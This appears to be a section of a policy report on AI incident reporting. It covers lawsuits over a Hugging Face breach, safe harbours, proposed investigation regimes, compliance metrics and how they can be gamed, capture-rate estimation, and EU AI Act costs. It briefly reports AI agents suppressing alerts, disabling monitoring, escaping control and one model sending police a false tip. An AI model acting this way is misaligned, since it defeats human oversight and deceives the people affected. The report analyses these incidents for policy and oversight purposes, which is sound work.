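Legal action over the Hugging Face breach began soon after OpenAI announced it in July. Several states sent the company a letter dated 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A non-profit sued over the breach in September (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). California followed on 16 November.

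The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also cites OpenAI's own publications. In one, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A cautious lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that not publishing such findings is safer.

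But the state also accuses OpenAI of not being candid enough. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. It told reporters that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major developer has found.

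The penalties themselves may be small. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost far more.

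The suit is an imperfect test of whether liability discourages reporting, because Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI, which could hardly have kept it secret. Any effect is more likely to show in incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed, which may include many of the 80.

Suppose the hospital provider privately discovers a near miss. Disclosing it would cost an expected €2 million in legal costs. Hiding it would cost €10 million if outsiders found out, but there is a 10% chance of that, so the expected cost is €1 million. On financial grounds alone, the provider would stay silent. Lawmakers could change this by cutting the expected cost of disclosure below €1 million, raising the cost of being caught hiding a near miss above €20 million, or raising the chance of discovery above 20%.

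### Safe harbours or public reports and penalties

A safe harbour protects those who report promptly and candidly from some penalties, which makes disclosure less risky. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and to penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends pilots. LawAI suggests a softer version for the EU, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. The Danish figures are the strongest evidence for all three proposals because they suggest that fear had suppressed most reports.

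There are good reasons not to copy aviation too closely. NASA's scheme mostly protects individual pilots who made honest mistakes, while an AI company may have chosen to run dangerous tests in a cheap environment. If a safe harbour covered that choice, the company would have less reason to pay for a better one. Victims also need to know what happened. Organisations that may have had stolen credentials to replace did not notice Anthropic's visits to their real systems. In another case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and the police learned the truth only in October.

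Public reports also spread lessons without needing a regulator to pass them on, and one such report led Anthropic to search its records. Experience with breach notification laws suggests that having to tell victims can itself reduce harm. But a full account of how an agent escaped might help someone else's agent do the same, which limits how open reports should be.

In aviation, US law bars courts from using the national accident investigators' reports as evidence in damages suits, but victims can still sue the airline and rely on the underlying facts. England's health service investigators similarly keep most of what staff tell them confidential. For AI, a sensible rule would give companies confidentiality and immunity for near misses they report within a few days, but leave them liable when outsiders suffer harm. A company should lose the protection if it leaves out something important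 that it knew, as Cruise did when it failed to mention that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian.

### Designs for investigation and sharing

The federal government has begun setting up a way to report AI incidents. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned a senior defence official to design the process. The voluntary federal practices published that month also ask companies to analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

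CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Ortega (2025) goes further in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, which would let a government agency order every relevant developer to fix its safeguards after one of them has an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab, that New York's law covers too few of the organisations that see AI failures.

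| Proposal | Who reports | Who investigates | How others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Companies under a legal duty, volunteers and the public | An independent agency | A standard classification makes reports comparable |
| GovAI | Frontier developers | Independent investigators, for serious incidents and near misses | Required sharing across the industry, with checks that developers carry out their fixes |
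| LawAI | Frontier developers, for all their general models | California's emergency office, with outside experts | Confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness; anonymised public findings |
| Ortega | Frontier developers | A government agency with access to the model | Binding orders to every relevant developer |
| Matias and Zhang | Organisations across the deployment supply chain | Not assigned; they call for standards and controls on conflicts of interest | Standard reports that cost less to file |

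CSET's public channel would help a nurse who suspects a problem with the hospital model, but England's experience suggests that it would need enough staff to read the reports. GovAI's proposal does the most to address the last step, checking the fix. The EU's code of practice already requires a root cause analysis, but GovAI notes that it requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

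LawAI makes the most specific proposal for California. The emergency office can currently share reports with the governor, legislators, federal officials and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI's proposal would let the office warn those developers, compel records and testimony, and publish its findings. It would also require developers to preserve evidence for five years. These powers would have been useful after the Hugging Face breach, although the office would also have needed staff who could distinguish a network fault from unsafe model behavior.

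Ortega's binding orders would be the surest way to get companies to make corrections, but they could also spread a bad correction. If the agency had acted on Anthropic's July explanation, every developer might have spent months fixing network settings without making their models any less reckless. An order should therefore require companies to test the correction and let the agency revise it.

All the proposals that rely on frontier developers have trouble with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, and the original developer has no logs of what happens on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If the hospital provider built its note-reading system on an open-weight model, only the provider and the hospitals would see it fail, and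 they would have to report the failure before anyone else using the same model could learn from it.

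## Measures of compliance, their costs and how they can mislead

To judge whether a provider meets its duties, an authority needs measures based on evidence that the provider does not control. Seven measures would cover documentation, auditability and reporting. The last column gives invented results for one year of the hospital model.

| Duty | Measure | Formula | Data source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
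| Documentation | Entries found true | True entries ÷ entries sampled | Random entries from the technical file, compared with logs, contracts and test data | 46 of 50, or 92% |
| Auditability | Decisions reconstructed | Decisions reconstructed ÷ decisions sampled | Patients drawn from the hospitals' admission lists | 59 of 59, or 100% |
| Auditability | Retrieval time | Time of complete delivery − time of request | The auditor's own notes | 31 hours for the slowest file |
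| Reporting | Reporting delay | Date the authority receives the report − date of discovery | The authority's register; the provider's alarms and messages | Median of 9 days |
| Reporting | Capture rate | Incidents in both the review and the reports ÷ all incidents in the review | Incident reports and an independent review of patient records | 12 of 30, or 40% |
| Reporting | Corrections completed | Corrections that an outsider has confirmed ÷ corrections due | Incident reports and retests | 8 of 10, or 80% |
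| Reporting | Recurrence | Incidents with the same cause per 100,000 decisions, before and after the correction | Incident reports and logs | 2, down from 9 |

The authority should publish the four percentages separately, because their average of 78% looks good even though the provider reported only 40% of the incidents that the reviewers found.

### Why counting reports is not enough

Mengesha and colleagues point out that people who monitor AI harms currently rely on raw counts from databases of news reports. A count of reports is the product of three quantities:

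reports = decisions × incidents per decision × capture rate

Suppose the number of reports about the hospital model doubles from 40 to 80. Any of the three could be the reason:

| Situation | Patients scored | Incidents per 100,000 patients | Capture rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200,000 | 50 | 40% | 40 |
| More failures | 200,000 | 100 | 40% | 80 |
| More use | 400,000 | 50 | 40% | 80 |
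| Better reporting or more media attention | 200,000 | 50 | 80% | 80 |

The number of incident reports can rise while the model becomes safer. If use tripled and incidents per patient fell by half, reports would rise from 40 to 60.

Public databases can mislead in the same way. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), growing public interest in AI inflates the totals in the AI Incident Database, but journalists may also cover fewer individual incidents as AI becomes routine, and this second effect is probably much larger. The number of articles filed under an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of them, and one such volunteer described stopping when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

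Recent totals are also incomplete. In Abraham and colleagues' data on driverless cars, incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they occurred, so a low count for the past six months may be due to reports that haven't been filed yet.

Rankings of companies by number of incidents are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both have enormous numbers of users and get a lot of press coverage, so the ranking doesn't show that their products are more dangerous per use.

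Mengesha and colleagues' framework responds to four problems with raw counts:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| AI incidents are complex and analysts lack a standard way to count them | Ask a structured question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period |
| A more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
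| Analysts treat missing data as an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, use indirect measures, state the level of confidence, and decline to answer if the evidence is too weak |
| Absolute numbers are sensitive to reporting bias | Compare trends, because a bias that stays the same largely cancels out |

They tested the framework on US users who talk to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which could easily have been misread as showing that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

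These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. Allowing for that uncertainty, the framework gives a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew, and a 32% probability that the trends are too unclear to classify.

Trends in reports are comparable only if reporting bias stays constant, but any new mandate is meant to change how much people report. If the EU's duties raised the capture rate (the share of incidents reported) from 20% to 60%, the number of reports would triple even if safety did not change. Authorities therefore need estimates of the capture rate from both before and after December 2027.

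### Estimating the capture rate from two sources

Suppose that in one year the authority receives reports of 40 incidents in which the hospital model missed a deteriorating patient, who was harmed as a result. Independent reviewers then screen the records of all 600 deteriorating patients whom the model missed. They find 30 incidents, 12 of which are among the 40 reported.

The reports therefore captured 12 of the reviewers' 30 incidents, or 40%. If they captured the same share of all incidents, the total is:

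40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together, the two sources contained 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 appeared in neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish are in a later catch. The US inspector general found a capture rate of this kind in hospitals, which had recorded 35% of harm events.

The estimate of the total assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a reported incident is as likely as any other to appear in the review. This assumption often fails because severe incidents are easier both to report and to find in the records. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated capture rate too high.

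The error can be large. Suppose there were really 200 incidents, 20 severe and 180 mild. The provider reports 80% of the severe incidents and about 13% of the mild ones, while the reviewers find 60% of the severe incidents and 10% of the mild ones. On average, this also produces 40 reports, 30 findings and an overlap of 12. The authority would calculate a capture rate of 40%, but the true rate would be 20%. Calculating severe and mild incidents separately would give the right totals in this example.

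The authority can also overestimate the total number of incidents, and so underestimate the capture rate, if reviewers concentrate on hospitals that rarely report or fail to recognise that two records describe the same incident. Either problem makes the overlap between the two sets of records too small.

Chance adds further uncertainty. With 12 matches among 30 incidents, the 95% interval for the capture rate is about 23% to 59%, so the total number of incidents could be from roughly 70 to 175 even if the sources are independent. This estimate is precise enough to show that many incidents go unreported, but not to detect an improvement in the capture rate from 40% to 50%.

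### How providers could game the measures

A provider that knows how an authority will judge it can improve its results without improving its system. Each measure therefore needs a check:

| Measure | How a provider could game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Entries found true | Write vague or trivial entries | Count untestable entries as failures, and sample the fields that affect decisions |
| Decisions reconstructed | Prepare easy cases, or write missing records after the request | Draw cases from admission lists, and compare the log with codes that the hospital stored at the time |
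| Retrieval time | Send incomplete files quickly | Stop the clock only when the auditor has every item |
| Reporting delay | Postpone the official "discovery" | Also measure from the first alarm or internal message |
| Capture rate | Define incidents narrowly | Have reviewers apply the authority's definition without knowing what the provider reported |
| Corrections completed | Promise only easy corrections | Agree the list after the investigation, then try to recreate the failure |
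| Recurrence | Attribute a repeat failure to a new cause, or stop reporting it | Have an outsider assign causes, and read the result alongside the capture rate |

Filler text now takes little effort to produce. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act, used a language model to generate 120 excerpts of plausible technical documentation for systems that do not exist. Convincing documentation is therefore weak evidence that a provider has done the work described.

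The score depends heavily on how an inspector treats vague entries. In the sample of 50, four entries were false. If the provider replaced those four with "the model performs well in typical settings", the score would rise from 92% to 100% with an inspector who skipped untestable statements, but stay at 92% with one who counted them as failures.

Narrow definitions can also produce a perfect score. A provider that counted only deaths as incidents could report all three deaths in a year and claim a capture rate of 100%, even if reviewers using a broader definition found 30 incidents. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and argues that high compliance costs and heavy fines together encourage companies to follow the letter of the AI Act while circumventing as much of it as they can.

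Loose definitions can mislead just as much in measures of disclosure. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. It counts an incident as covered if the filing disclosed the relevant type of risk, so one general sentence about biased algorithms could cover a dozen separate cases of discrimination. The paper acknowledges that a stricter comparison of the texts would count fewer incidents as covered.

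It is harder to prove that a company has dated its discovery of an incident too late. Suppose an automatic monitor raises an alarm on 1 June, the company concludes on 25 June that an incident has occurred, and it files its report on 30 June. The delay is five days if counted from the company's conclusion and 29 days if counted from the alarm. Some investigation is legitimate because many alarms are false, so the authority should record both figures and ask for an explanation when they differ widely. It would also need the legal power to see the alarm records.

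Authorities need to check their own data too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that several entries in public incident databases might not qualify as AI incidents under some definitions. It recommends regular audits for misreporting and misclassification. An authority could also apply the two-inspector test to a random sample of its own classifications.

### What compliance is expected to cost

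When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. An outside review of the documentation, if the law required one, would add another €3,000 to €7,500.

These figures draw on research commissioned from outside experts, whose estimate was much higher. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated that five requirements (data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness) would together cost about €29,300, or 17% of the development cost. After subtracting work that companies would do anyway, the researchers expected about €18,600, or 11%, by 2025.

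The Commission excluded accuracy and robustness, because any competent company would test for them, and human oversight, because that cost falls mostly on the system's users. This left about €10,800, including €4,390 for documentation and traceability. The Commission also assumed that companies already did about a third of the work. Incident reporting was not among the five requirements.

The documentation estimate is based on a rate of €32 an hour for a company's own labour, which most of the experts at the study's workshop thought too low for AI specialists. At €64 an hour, the estimate would roughly double.

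The main dispute concerns the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems must have. Renda and colleagues based these estimates largely on an expert's figures for a medical device company with 100 employees:

| Cost | No quality system yet | Existing quality system to upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost, including the first product | €193,000 to €330,050 | €117,750 to €174,800 |
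| Upkeep each year | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Documentation and outside review for each later product | €13,000 to €37,500 | €13,000 to €37,500 |

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff excluded the cost of a quality system because most companies that make AI systems already had one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it and warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, the research centre that led the study, calls this figure too high and suggests that the think tank simply added €330,000 and €71,400 together.

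But the study gives €401,450 as the upper end of the first-year cost for a company with 100 employees and no quality system. The figure is a fair worst case for that company, but it is misleading for one that already has a quality system or is past its first year.

CEPS has a stronger case for rejecting the think tank's claim that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. That total appears to come from applying the 17% to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone would reduce the total to about €3 billion.

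*Red Teaming AI Policy* repeated the old 17% and €400,000 figures in 2025, and *AIReg-Bench* repeated the 17%, so estimates that look independent can come from the same study. In a separate 2025 study, Germany's AI industry association put operating costs at €300,000 a year, certification at more than €200,000 and personnel at €100,000, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The association's members know their own costs, but they also benefit from lighter rules. All these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

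If the hospital provider had 60 employees and no quality system, its first-year cost under the study's formula would be about €225,000 to €335,000, or €1.10 to €1.70 for each of the 200,000 patients. Upkeep would then cost 36 cents a patient. If the provider served only one hospital with 5,000 patients, upkeep would cost more than €14 a patient.

The measures proposed above would cost less than the quality system. Checking 50 entries at an hour each, 59 decisions at half an hour each and 600 patient records at 20 minutes each would take about 280 hours a year. At €100 an hour, this comes to €28,000, or 14 cents a patient. Most of that is for the record review, and several providers could split its cost if hospitals used one review to assess all their AI systems.

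### Small firms, reuse and empty paperwork

There is a strong case that these duties burden small firms, because much of the cost does not depend on a firm's size. In Renda and colleagues' model, a firm with 50 employees and no quality system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year, about 80% of what a firm with 100 employees would pay. Some of the companies and experts they interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small firms and individual developers also often lack the legal expertise to interpret the rules.

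Special treatment for small firms can create problems when they grow. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, describes a "cliff effect", in which one funding round or rapid hiring can push a company over the size limit before its compliance work has caught up. It therefore supported extending relief to small mid-caps, which the EU did in July 2026. This helps companies just above the old limit, but the cliff remains at a higher number of employees.

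Supporters of the duties reply that costs fall with reuse. By the study's figures, a company that builds a new quality system and uses it for five products would pay an average of €49,000 to €96,000 per product, excluding upkeep, instead of €193,000 to €330,050 for one product. This is a good argument for companies with several products, but it has little force for a start-up with only one. Reuse may therefore widen the advantage of large companies.

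Standard forms and shared services should help small firms more, because they replace work that each firm would otherwise do alone. Participants in the study's workshop suggested platforms that would let small firms share the cost of a quality system. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists the support in the AI Act itself, including standard templates, a help desk and a simplified quality system for firms with fewer than ten employees and less than €2 million in turnover. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that companies and other stakeholders often wanted clearer guidance more than new rules. It also describes a proposal for a single channel for reporting cybersecurity incidents under several EU laws.

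The savings from this are uncertain. Eunews (2025) reported estimated savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler requirements for small and mid-sized companies, including for technical documentation. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates for the EU's wider package of digital reforms as too simple and one-sided. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues from the opposite side of the debate that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real".

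The study's estimate of the saving from testing an AI system together with the product that contains it also looks doubtful. Renda and colleagues put the cost of an outside assessment at €23,000 if the system is tested on its own and €16,800 if it is tested with the product. But their itemised charges for the outside body total €14,400 in both cases. The only saving they itemise is €2,400 for the company's own paperwork.

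Even duties that take little work can turn into a formality. California's AI law, for example, requires large frontier developers to file quarterly risk summaries even if nothing has changed. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation broadly supports the law but warns that such filings could bury useful information unless the state analyses and shares them. California could accept a one-line signed statement when nothing has changed and check a random sample of those statements. It could also publish the share of filings that led it to ask a question, issue a warning or require a correction. If that share stayed near zero for several years while the capture rate was low, the state would have good reason to redesign the form.
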